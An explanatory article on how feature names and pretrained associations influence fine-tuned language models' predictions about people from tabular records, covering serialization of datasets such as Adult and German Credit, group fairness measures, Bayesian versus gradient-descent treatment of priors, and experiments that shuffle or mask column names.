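# How feature names influence fine-tuned language models' predictions about people

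## How a record about a person becomes a text prediction

Banks, employers and public agencies keep much of what they know about people in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each characteristic, such as age, sex, marital status or occupation. Analysts have long trained statistical models on these tables to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or an employee will resign. In the 2020s researchers began to use large language models for this too. A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Researchers write each person's row as a few sentences followed by a question, train the model further on rows for which they already know the answer, and then use it to predict the answer for other people.

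A language model's earlier training on text has tied words in those sentences, such as "divorced", "executive" and "female", to other words about money, debt and work. These associations can affect a prediction alongside whatever the model learns from the table. This makes the model hard to check, because an auditor can usually inspect the training records but seldom the text behind the associations.

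### One row, from table to prediction

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) is a dataset of 48,842 people from 1994 US census data. The task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues counted 118 fairness articles that used it between 2014 and mid-2021, more than for any other dataset. One row describes a 30-year-old woman from Taiwan who has never married. She is the child of the head of her household, holds a bachelor's degree and works 52 hours a week in an executive job in the private sector.

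*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) uses this row to illustrate its method. The first step is to serialize the row, or write it out as text. The standard template turns each column into a short sentence: "The Sex is Female. The Marital status is never married." The column label ("Marital status") is the feature name, and the entry ("never married") is the feature value.

Someone has to choose those words. For example, Hegselmann and colleagues changed the column heading "hours_per_week" to "work hours per week", and the entry "private" to "private sector employee". They also had language models write the sentences, but the results were worse. For the woman from Taiwan, a model called T0 wrote a passage that starts with a never-married "Kim" and ends by describing a man who has a bachelor's degree and works 52 hours a week.

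After the serialized row comes the task question: "Does this person earn more than 50000 dollars per year? Yes or no?" A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The researchers take only the probabilities of the two answer words and rescale them so that they add up to one:

P(over $50,000) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.20, and spreads the rest over other words. The prediction is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%.

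The model has had no training on the table up to this point, which makes its prediction zero-shot. Fine-tuning trains it on rows labelled with their known outcomes. After each batch of rows, the researchers adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the correct answer word more probable. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of T0 on as few as four labelled rows and as many as a whole dataset.

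Researchers can also use in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts labelled rows in the prompt before the record of the person whose outcome is being predicted. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the same data zero-shot, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and with fine-tuning on the entire training set. Findings from one set-up may not hold in another. Much of the published evidence on feature names comes from prompting, and fifty rows in a prompt give a model far less opportunity to unlearn an association than repeated weight updates on tens of thousands of rows.

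### What a conventional model receives

A logistic regression or a decision tree gets the same row as numbers. The analyst turns each category into columns of zeros and ones, so that "Female" becomes a 1 in one column and a 0 in the next. Logistic regression then fits

log-odds of earning over $50,000 = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a coded entry and each b is a weight that the procedure estimates from the records. The column headings appear nowhere in the formula. If the analyst renames "sex" to "column 7", every weight and every prediction stays as it was. The same goes for a decision tree, which splits the records on the coded entries. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, draw this contrast in general terms: conventional models typically learn from the numerical values alone, while language models can also use the information in the names.

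A mistake in a much-used dataset illustrates the contrast. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 borrowers and classes them as good or bad credit risks. Its columns have headings like "Attribute9" and entries like "A92", which the accompanying code table wrongly translates as a woman who is divorced, separated or married. According to the corrected version, the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men share that code, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the column. Fabris and colleagues add that the table reverses the codes in the foreign-worker column. If the table were right, fewer than 5% of a German bank's borrowers would be German.

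None of this affects a logistic regression, for which A92 is only a category that differs from A91. A language model receives the translation. The German Credit row that Hegselmann and colleagues print as an example contains both "female : divorced/separated/married" and "foreign worker: yes". On the corrected coding, that borrower may well be a single man and is not a foreign worker. (The error also undermines any measurement of sex differences on this dataset, and Liu and colleagues are among the many who have made one.)

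The question is how much a prediction depends on what the words in a record mean, given the same training records. Logistic regression's predictions don't depend on meaning at all, by design. One way to measure the dependence in a language model is to fine-tune two copies on the same records, one with the real feature names and one with masked names (neutral identifiers such as "feature_001"), and compare their predictions for the same person.

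The choice of comparison matters. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate two quantities that researchers often run together, both of them differences in a model's overall performance:

content sensitivity = performance with the correct words − performance with altered words

predictive utility = performance with the correct words − performance with the meaning removed

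A model can predict badly with misleading feature names even if the correct names don't improve its predictions. Its content sensitivity is then large and its predictive utility is close to zero. Neither quantity determines the prediction for a particular person, since two equally accurate models can disagree about who earns more than $50,000.

Column names affect at least some models fine-tuned on serialized tables. *Data Language Models* (2026) reports that when column names were removed, the ROC-AUC of TabuLa-8B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3, fell by about 0.07, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The test comes from the developers of a competing model, and it measured accuracy across many tables, not predictions about people in particular.

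### Where an association can come from

A model's prior is the set of associations it has with a feature before it receives any task data. The training signal is the relation between features and outcomes in the fine-tuning records. An association, such as one between sex and income, can be in the records, the prior, or both.

Hegselmann and colleagues published regression weights that can be used to find all three in Adult. They fitted one logistic regression to T0's zero-shot predictions, to show which entries pushed the model towards "Yes", and another to people's real incomes. The comparison below takes pairs of entries and subtracts the second entry's weight from the first's. A positive number means that the first entry goes with higher income, other features being equal.

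| Pair of entries | T0, zero-shot | Census records | Where the association is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree vs. high-school graduate | +4.53 | +1.46 | Both |
| Male vs. female | +2.66 | +0.71 | Both |
| Machine operator or inspector vs. executive or manager | +2.09 | −1.10 | Prior only; the records point the other way |
| "Other relative" in the household vs. "not in family" | +0.14 | −1.02 | Records only, or nearly so |

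The signs of the coefficients are more trustworthy than their sizes here, because one regression is fitted to a model's answers and the other to actual incomes. T0 is also an old model, and a current one would probably not rank machine operators above managers.

If an association is only in the records, a fine-tuned model that reproduces it learned it from the records. An association that is only in the prior and survives fine-tuning comes from what the model already associated with the words. The link between sex and income is harder to trace because it is in both. The records and the prior push predictions in the same direction, so a low prediction for a woman looks the same whichever of them produced it. An auditor who sees that the model's pattern matches the records therefore cannot conclude that the records caused it.

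Records can also lack the information needed to distinguish one input's effect from another's. Ma and colleagues built prediction tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs had the same value in every example, so only their names differed. The models' predictions depended on those names, and swapping them reversed the predicted relation. The experiment used in-context learning on physics tasks rather than fine-tuning on data about people, but tables about people have similar gaps, such as a combination of occupation and family status that hardly occurs in the training rows.

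T0's prior was often right on average. The five entries that counted most in favour of a high income in its zero-shot predictions were all among the top seven in the regression on real incomes. Such knowledge helps when there are few training rows, so the prior is not simply an error to remove.

The same prior can be wrong for the people in a particular dataset. Hegselmann and colleagues mention inflation, since $50,000 was a much higher salary in 1994 than in most of the text a model learns from. German Credit records whether each borrower has a telephone, but its loans date from 1973 to 1975, when not having one presumably meant something different than it would now. Fabris and colleagues point out that the dataset also leaves out everyone the bank turned down. A link between unemployment and default that holds among all applicants may be much weaker among the unemployed people who were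 given loans.

A prior can be accurate but unlawful or unfair to use. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, however well either predicts repayment. Measured accuracy is also only as reliable as the outcome label. COMPAS, the other standard dataset in this field, covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The usual task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, but the label records new arrests, so it depends on where and whom the police arrest. A model whose prior links race to crime could score well against this label because news reports and arrest records share the same distortion.

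### Names, values and outcome labels

Experiments on this subject work by changing some of the words, and their descriptions are easy to confuse. "Label permutation" can mean shuffling the labels of columns, the entries under them, or the answers. For a woman who works in sales and earns less than $50,000, the main manipulations look like this:

| Change | Serialized record | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
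| None | The sex is female. The occupation is sales. | No |
| Name permutation | The occupation is female. The sex is sales. | No |
| Masked names | The feature_001 is female. The feature_002 is sales. | No |
| Value permutation | The sex is male. The occupation is farming. | No |
| Flipped outcome label | The sex is female. The occupation is sales. | Yes |

When Hegselmann and colleagues permute names or values, they apply the same swap to every record. All women become "male" and all men "female", so the table still separates the two groups. A logistic regression on the categories would lose no information, and any change in a language model's behaviour has to do with the words. Flipping outcome labels differs because it changes the training signal. Liu and colleagues flipped the answers of the examples in their prompts, which tests how far a model follows examples that contradict its prior.

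Some studies change several things at once. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) compares original tables with a masked version in which column numbers replace the feature names, and "Class 0" and "Class 1" replace the answers. If accuracy falls on the masked version, the cause could be the loss of the feature names, the loss of the answers' meaning, or both.

Masking the feature names leaves much of the meaning in the values. Adult's "relationship" column, for example, includes the entries "Husband" and "Wife". Even under the heading "feature_008", the word "Wife" reveals a person's sex and marital status. An experiment that finds little effect from masking names therefore shows only that the model doesn't need the original headings, not that it ignores what words mean.

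### Two ways to measure a group gap

Most fairness studies in this area report differences between groups. Liu and colleagues use two standard ones, and subtract the figure for the advantaged group from the figure for the disadvantaged group. The statistical parity difference compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction:

P(favourable prediction | group 1) − P(favourable prediction | group 2)

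The equality of opportunity difference makes the same comparison, but only among people whose real outcome was favourable:

P(favourable prediction | favourable outcome, group 1) − P(favourable prediction | favourable outcome, group 2)

In a hypothetical sample of 100 women and 100 men, 20 of the women and 40 of the men earn more than $50,000. A model predicts a high income for 15 women, 12 of them correctly, and for 40 men, 32 of them correctly. The statistical parity difference is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. The equality of opportunity difference is 12/20 − 32/40 = −0.20, because the model correctly predicts a high income for 60% of the high-earning women and 80% of the high-earning men.

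The two measures can give different results. A model that made no mistakes on these 200 people would have an equality of opportunity difference of zero, but a statistical parity difference of −0.20 because incomes differ between the two groups.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrests. In the published counts, 41% of black defendants and 65% of white defendants received low-risk scores. If a low-risk score counts as the favourable prediction, this is a statistical parity difference of −24 percentage points. Among defendants who had no new arrest within two years, the shares were 55% and 77%, an equality of opportunity difference of −21 points. Those gaps arose without a language model, so finding gaps of that size in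 a fine-tuned model's predictions would not, on its own, show that feature names contributed to them.

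## What the model assumes beforehand, and when data should correct it

To find out whether feature names contributed to a gap between groups, an auditor first needs to know the direction and strength of the model's prior, and how far the training records should have moved it. Researchers have measured priors by prompting models not fine-tuned for the task. Bayesian statistics has a short formula for how far the records should move a prior. Fine-tuning doesn't follow that formula, but comparing the two helps show where a prior is likely to persist.

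### Measuring a prior through predictions

Hegselmann and colleagues fitted two regressions, one to T0's zero-shot answers about income and one to people's real incomes. The previous section gave a few of their weights. Each regression uses the features in the record as inputs and has 106 weights. The weights are in log-odds, so a difference of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a "Yes".

The sizes of the two sets of weights are hard to compare. The regression on real incomes used a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, while the one on T0's answers used a penalty that only shrinks them. Real incomes also depend on luck and on factors missing from the census data. T0's answers depend only on the text, so a regression can fit them more closely and tends to produce larger weights.

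The table subtracts the second entry's weight from the first's, as before. (The figures that involve "divorced" are approximate.)

| Pair of entries | T0, zero-shot | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| Married and living with spouse vs. never married | +1.78 | +2.66 |
| Married and living with spouse vs. divorced | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Separated vs. divorced | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Executive or manager vs. clerical worker | −0.74 | +0.77 |
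| Farming or fishing vs. sales | −4.71 | −1.28 |

T0's prior about marriage agreed well with the records, but it also ranked separated people far above divorced people, which the records don't support, and clerical workers above managers. It was broadly right about education but gave a master's degree more weight than a doctorate, the reverse of their order in the records.

This prior looks more like a rough ranking of people from poor to rich than knowledge of a particular salary. Hegselmann and colleagues adjusted the dollar amounts for the 1.79-fold rise in prices between the census and T0's training, but accuracy stayed at 80%. Rewording the question, for example to "Does this person earn a lot of money?", didn't change the ranking either.

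One way to measure how useful a prior is is to count the labelled training rows that a model without it needs to perform as well. Zero-shot, T0 ranked people in Adult with a ROC-AUC (AUC) of 0.84, which an ordinary logistic regression needed between 64 and 128 labelled rows to match. On German Credit, T0's zero-shot AUC was 0.53, so its prior helped very little there. The prompt's wording may partly explain this. It asked "Does this person receive a credit?", but the outcome label concerns whether the borrower was a good risk, and a model could have quite different associations with the two.

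### Reading a prior from the next word

T0's weights come from predictions about whole people. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, read the prior for one feature at a time. Their method, LoID, gives a language model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on risk of stroke is" and looks at the probabilities of two possible next words:

score = log( P("positive") / P("negative") )

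If "positive" has a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. LoID repeats this with ten phrasings. It uses the average score as the mean of the prior for that feature, and the standard deviation across phrasings as the prior's uncertainty. A Bayesian logistic regression then combines these priors with training records, without any fine-tuning of the language model.

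Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested this on deliberately unrepresentative training data. In the Adult dataset, they removed everyone under 28 from the training set, then predicted incomes for people of all ages. An ordinary logistic regression did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.414. With LoID's priors, its AUC rose to 0.745, not far below the 0.809 of a regression trained on a representative sample. A neutral prior centred on zero reached only 0.510, so most of the gain came from what the language model associated with the features. Across 15 datasets, LoID recovered an average of 42% of the performance lost to the unrepresentative data.

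On some datasets the priors made predictions worse. In predicting which bank customers would take out a term deposit, AUC fell from 0.780 to 0.652. In predicting a power plant's output, the mean squared error was 24 with a neutral prior and 510 with LoID's priors. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues attributed this to priors that had plausible directions but the wrong sizes, and that the method treated as more certain than they were. They saw a similar problem in Google's Gemma 3, which gave worse results on average than the older Gemma 2 because its associations were more confident, including the wrong ones.

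The measurement also depends heavily on how the features are worded and which model is used. Describing the same Adult features in different styles moved the AUC between 0.636 and 0.767, and with another model, Qwen 2.5, it was 0.494. A rival method that asks a language model to write out its priors in words got 0.530 at best on the same data. An auditor therefore can't learn a model's prior about divorced people just by asking it.

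LoID's numbers warrant caution for two further reasons. First, "positive" can mean that a feature raises the outcome or that it is good, and these are opposites when the outcome is the risk of a stroke. Second, the spread across phrasings measures how consistently a model completes sentences, which has little to do with how much evidence supports the association. A stereotype repeated in similar form across the internet would get a small standard deviation, and the regression would treat it as well established.

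### Associations that are too strong

A prior can have the right direction and still exaggerate. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of real respondents. They gave two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models a person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and asked how that person would answer. None of the models had been fine-tuned on survey data.

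For each question, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

The measure is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if everyone within a group gives the same answer. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models.

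Asking for a single answer may account for some of this exaggeration. If a model always gives the most common answer for each kind of person, disagreement within groups disappears and η² goes up. But the exaggeration also appeared when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of every possible answer. More capable models did no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

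Chen and colleagues studied attitudes rather than incomes or resignations, and they make no claim about fine-tuned models. But if priors about defaults or resignations are exaggerated in the same way, fine-tuning has to change the model's predictions more before they match the records. Checking only that a prior has the right sign wouldn't reveal the exaggeration.

### How far the records should move a prior

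In Bayesian statistics, a prior for a single effect has a mean, which is the best guess before seeing any data, and a standard deviation, which expresses how uncertain that guess is. The data supply an estimate of their own, with a standard error. If both are roughly normal (bell-shaped), the combined estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × prior mean + (1 − w) × data estimate

w = (1/s₀²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

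Here s₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and s₁ is the standard error of the data estimate. Each source counts in proportion to its precision, defined as 1/s².

Suppose a company wants to predict which employees will leave. The model's prior is that being divorced raises the log-odds of leaving by 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In this company, divorced employees are in fact no more likely to leave than anyone else, and the records show an effect of exactly zero. (All the numbers are invented.)

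| Divorced employees in the records | Standard error | Weight on the prior | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.64 |

With 400 divorced employees, the prior has a precision of 1/0.4² = 6.25 and the data have 1/0.2² = 25. The prior's weight is 6.25/31.25, or 20%, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With 25 employees, the standard error is four times as large, so the data's precision drops to about 1.56, the prior's weight rises to 80%, and the estimate is 0.64.

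If comparable employees have a 15% chance of leaving, an estimate of 0.16 gives a divorced employee a 17% chance, and an estimate of 0.64 gives a 25% chance. The increase from 15% to 25% comes entirely from the prior, since nothing in the company's records supports it.

In this example, the prior has as much weight as data from 100 divorced employees. An overconfident prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.4 would have as much weight as data from 1,600, and the estimate would be 0.64 even with 400 divorced employees in the records.

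The prior may still be right when the data disagree with it. A company with 25 divorced employees may have seen only three or four of them leave, so its records could easily show no link between divorce and leaving by chance. In a dataset of 508 patients with head and neck cancer, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues found that marijuana users were less common among those whose cancer came back. They regard this as a quirk of a small sample and want the prior to override it. Favoring the prior when data are scarce can keep a model from learning a chance pattern, but it can also preserve a stereotype, and an auditor can't determine which is happening from the records of 25 people.

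### Small groups in large datasets

The formula depends on how many people carry information about the effect in question. A company could fine-tune a model on data from 50,000 employees, only 25 of whom are widowed. The model's overall accuracy would be almost the same whether or not its prior about widowed people was right. Groups defined by several features are smaller still. The data may include thousands of women, thousands of engineers and hundreds of divorced employees, but only a handful of divorced women engineers.

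Conventional models have a similar problem but a different default. The penalty in the regression on real incomes acts like a prior centred on zero. The regression gave people from Taiwan, such as the woman in the previous section, a weight of exactly zero. Either they earn about what their other features would predict, or there are too few of them to tell; the weight would be zero in both cases. T0 gave Taiwan a weight of +1.97 and Portugal a weight of −2.05, although the records for Portugal pointed slightly in the opposite direction. Where records are scarce, a conventional model tends to treat a nationality as irrelevant, while a language model can rely on whatever associations the country's name has in text.

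### Features that occur together

More records don't always help. If every man in a company's records is a husband, "male" and "husband" always appear together. The records can then show the two words' combined effect, but not how much each word contributes, no matter how many employees are included.

Say the prior gives "male" +1.0 and "husband" +0.2, with equal uncertainty, and the records put the combined effect at +0.6. The prior total of 1.2 is too high by 0.6. Bayesian updating divides the correction in proportion to each prior's variance:

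new "male" effect = 1.0 − 0.6 × s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are now the prior standard deviations for "male" and "husband". Because these are equal, each effect falls by 0.3, to +0.7 for "male" and −0.1 for "husband". The total now matches the records perfectly. The difference between the two effects is still 0.8, exactly as it was before training. When the company hires an unmarried man, the model applies +0.7 to him, though the records contain nobody like him and would fit an effect of zero equally well.

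The overlap in Adult is only partial, since it includes many unmarried men, but it is enough to make individual weights misleading. On the weights for "male" and "female" alone, both T0 and the records favour men. A married man, however, is usually also listed as "Husband" and a married woman as "Wife", and those words have weights too. Adding them up gives a different picture:

| | T0, zero-shot | Census records |
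|---|---|---|
| "Male" + "Husband" | +2.42 | −0.21 |
| "Female" + "Wife" | +0.78 | +0.25 |
| Difference | +1.64 | −0.46 |

With the same job, education and hours, T0 favours the husband, while the regression on real incomes slightly favours the wife. The regression weights are only a summary, and the penalty affects how they divide between overlapping entries, so the −0.46 is not a precise estimate. The overall link between sex and income is hard to trace because the prior and the records agree about it, as the previous section explained. They seem to disagree about married couples, so if a fine-tuned model still favoured husbands over otherwise identical wives, that preference would come from its prior.

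### Where fine-tuning departs from the formula

A Bayesian calculation includes the prior explicitly and weighs it against the data. Standard fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and uses gradient descent to change them in small steps that reduce the error on the training records. The prior determines where training starts, but the error includes no term for it.

As a result, rereading a record during gradient descent moves the model's weights just as a new record would. Suppose a model has a single weight for "divorced", which starts at 0.8, and is trained on the 25 divorced employees from before. Each time training reaches one of them, the weight moves 1% of the way towards zero, the value that fits the records. After one pass through the data the weight is 0.62, close to the Bayesian 0.64. After ten passes it is 0.06, and after thirty it is practically zero. The Bayesian answer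 stays at 0.64 however often the analyst rereads the same 25 records. With 400 divorced employees, one pass brings the weight down to 0.01.

The number of passes over the training data, or epochs, therefore matters for any fine-tuned model. Hegselmann and colleagues used 30 epochs on small training sets from public data. On a large set of health insurance claims, they used ten epochs when training on up to 256 rows and three when training on more. If a company makes only one pass over its records to save money, its model could keep far more of the prior for smaller groups than a model trained for longer.

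Long training also has a drawback, because it replaces the prior with whatever happened to those 25 people. A similar effect appeared in a different kind of network, a small one that learns artificial languages. McCoy and Griffiths had tried to build a Bayesian prior into its starting weights. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a favourable starting point is not a prior. The original study had stopped training after 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues continued to 55, the network overfitted in all 56 test languages, most visibly where the test strings were unlike the training strings. A Bayesian learner would normally resist overfitting however long it ran.

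The analogy is exact for linear models. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, point out that stopping gradient descent early in a linear model is equivalent to a normal prior centred on the starting weights. For nonlinear models such as neural networks, they claim only that early stopping favours solutions near the start. Well and colleagues add that someone has to choose when to stop, and that a fixed number of epochs will produce the right balance between prior and data only by luck.

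Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, interpret early stopping in more general Bayesian terms. If training starts from many random points and stops early, the resulting models are like samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. But a company that fine-tunes a published language model starts from a single point, so it gets no spread of models from which to measure uncertainty.

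The step size also matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) analyses a simplified two-layer network with fewer training examples than weights. Small and large steps both brought the training error close to zero, but the network stayed closer to its pretrained features with small steps. Two fine-tuned models could therefore fit a company's records equally well but retain different amounts of the prior. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues report in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the relative size of the starting weights in different layers also affects how far a network reuses its old features or refines them. They checked the theory on image classifiers and on transformers that do modular arithmetic. Neither paper's experiments used records about people.

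For features that always occur together, gradient descent gives much the same answer as the formula. In a linear model, it would change the weights for "male" and "husband" by the same amount at every step, so the difference of 0.8 between them would remain after any number of epochs.

Researchers can use data to set how much a language model's prior counts. In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to score each feature's relevance. They then train conventional models that rely on those scores to different degrees, including not at all, and weight the models by how well they predict records held out of training. If the scores are misleading, the models that don't use them get most of the weight. Ordinary fine-tuning has no setting that turns the prior off. But this method's held-out accuracy is an average over everyone, so a prior that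 helps with most employees would still get weight even if it was wrong about the 25 divorced ones.

### When the records fit more than one rule

A dataset is called underspecified when it supports several rules equally well, so that the model's earlier training determines which one it learns. The company in which every man is a husband is an example. To find out which rule a model tends to learn, experimenters train it on such a dataset and then test it on cases where the rules disagree.

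*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested which features GPT-3 favoured when it learned from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In some of the prompts, a text's sentiment and punctuation predicted the answer equally well, and GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. Instructions and more meaningful answer words could shift such preferences, but strong ones were hard to overcome.

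*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, which was whether "the" came before "a". RoBERTa tended to rely on grammatical rules only after enough pretraining. The paper distinguishes between being able to detect a feature and tending to rely on it, since a model can do the first without the second. Some versions of the training data also included examples that fitted only one of the rules. An auditor could similarly add records of unmarried men, for example, to see how many it takes to change the model's predictions.

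Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict a feature's influence after fine-tuning: how easy it is to extract from the pretrained model's internal state, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias toward easily extracted features when training uses rewards in place of correct answers. Ease of extraction is a different kind of prior from the one in the formula. A model that doesn't associate being a wife with leaving a job might still come to rely on the word "Wife", because it is easier to pick out than a pattern across salary, commuting distance and years of service. The experiments used sentences, so it is unclear whether this happens with serialized records.

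Measuring a model's prior before fine-tuning may not be enough to predict what the model does afterwards. Yang and Park (2026, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*) trained 278 small transformers on artificial statements about the positions of cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned all the models on a new task, calculating angles between cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples combined cities from both.

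Accuracy on the combined test ranged from 7% to 50%. Median accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was 89%, and models that failed the combined test did as well on these examples as models that passed. In a further experiment, Yang and Park trained two weak models to imitate a strong model's outputs before fine-tuning. This brought the weak models' outputs closer to the strong model's, but their accuracy on the combined test stayed at about 7%. When Yang and Park instead copied the strong model's internal representation of the cities, accuracy rose to 28% and 27%.

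T0's regression weights and LoID's scores both describe a model's outputs. If large language models behave like these small ones, two models with the same measured prior could, after identical fine-tuning, make different predictions about the kinds of people missing from the records. A test set drawn from the same records wouldn't reveal the difference, because those people are missing from it too.

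## Experiments that shuffle or mask feature names

The most direct test of whether a fine-tuned model uses feature names is to change the names and leave everything else alone. Researchers have done this since 2022, mainly with T0 and OpenAI's GPT-3. They found that correct names help most when there are few training examples, and that most of the benefit is gone after a few hundred. But these tests measure average performance, and they usually keep most of the words that describe a person.

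### Shuffled names in GPT-3

In *LIFT*, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 and a smaller open model, GPT-J, on tables written out as text. Their basic template used x1, x2 and so on in place of feature names, followed by a question about the value of y. For datasets with meaningful column headings, they also wrote prompts that used the headings and described the task.

The paper tests the effect of feature names with seven prompt templates and reports the results for GPT-3 only. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two prompt formats. "Majority" is the score from always guessing the most common answer.

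| Dataset | Majority | No names | Shuffled names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 42.7 | 57.7 / 57.4 | 56.3 / 57.1 | 57.4 / 56.3 |
| Teaching assistants' ratings | 35.5 | 65.6 / 66.7 | 60.2 / 64.5 | 69.9 / 69.9 |
| Vehicle outlines | 25.9 | 70.2 / 72.0 | 70.2 / 69.2 | 75.3 |
| German Credit | 70.0 | 71.3 / 67.8 | 73.0 / 71.7 | 72.3 / 74.2 |

Dinh and colleagues concluded that correct names help on every dataset except contraceptive choice, and that shuffling the names lowers accuracy by a significant margin. The evidence is thin, especially on the datasets about people. On German Credit, shuffled names did slightly better than correct ones in one format and worse in the other. If the test set was a fifth of the 1,000 borrowers, the larger of those differences amounts to five people. The dataset on teaching assistants has only 151 rows, so a gain of four points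 is roughly one more correct prediction, and the standard deviations were between five and nine points.

One of the prompts without feature names also left out the task description and the words for the categories, as Sheem and colleagues later pointed out, so a lower score could come from any of these omissions. Shuffling the names avoids this problem, but a lower score could then mean either that the model lost useful information or that the wrong names misled it.

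The *LIFT* experiments also show that pretraining helps even without feature names. Using the basic template, Dinh and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-J with a copy whose weights they had randomized before fine-tuning. On a dataset of wines, the ordinary model classified 94% correctly and the random one 22%. On a dataset of wholesale customers, the figures were 85% and 52%. The two training procedures weren't identical, because they trained all the weights of the random copy but only a small set of added weights in the ordinary model. Masking the names therefore removes what a language model associates with the column headings but leaves the rest of what it learned in pretraining, so it still differs from a conventional model.

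### Swapped names and swapped values in T0

Hegselmann and colleagues ran a more detailed test on T0, using nine public datasets and zero to 512 labelled examples. They wrote each record as a list, with lines such as "Marital status: never married", and altered the list in three ways. One version kept the feature values and dropped the names. The other two used the permutations described in the first section. One of these attached the names to the wrong columns, and the other swapped the values within each column. Before swapping the values, the researchers sorted numbers such as age into ten ranges.

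These are the ROC-AUC scores on Adult, the census dataset on income:

| Labelled examples | Correct list | Values only | Permuted names | Permuted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 512 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

(The first score is below the 0.84 mentioned in the previous section because T0 did better with full sentences than with lists when it had no examples.)

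Permuting the names lowered the score by 0.14 with no examples and by 0.01 with 16. Hegselmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the average over all nine datasets, where permuting the names made a difference only up to about 16 examples. They concluded that T0 uses the link between names and values when it has few examples, and can learn a new link when it has enough.

Permuting the values lowered the AUC far more, to 0.26, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Given one high earner and one low earner picked at random, T0 would give the high earner the higher score only 26% of the time. It was applying its associations to the wrong people, so it ranked many of them in reverse. The model needed between 8 and 16 examples to get past 0.5, and with 512 its AUC was still 0.04 behind.

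That last gap may come from sorting the numbers into ten ranges rather than from the prior. Sorting discards information, since someone who works 41 hours a week may get the same entry as someone who works 48. Sheem and colleagues therefore concluded that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the values' meaning. A cleaner test would sort the numbers into the same ranges in the unpermuted version too.

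### Why the value words matter for people

The difference between the two permutations matters for records about people because value words such as "Wife" keep their meaning when an experimenter masks or permutes the feature names. Given the line "Occupation: female", a model can ignore the wrong heading and still apply whatever it associates with being female.

Names matter more when the values mean little without them. Hegselmann and colleagues' Car dataset has entries such as "low" and "medium" under headings that include buying price, maintenance costs and safety score. "Low" is good for price but bad for safety, so the entry alone doesn't indicate whether someone should buy the car. Permuting the names lowered T0's zero-shot AUC from 0.79 to 0.39. The gap was still 0.16 with 16 examples and 0.05 with 32, so the finding that names stop mattering after 16 examples holds on average but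 not for every dataset.

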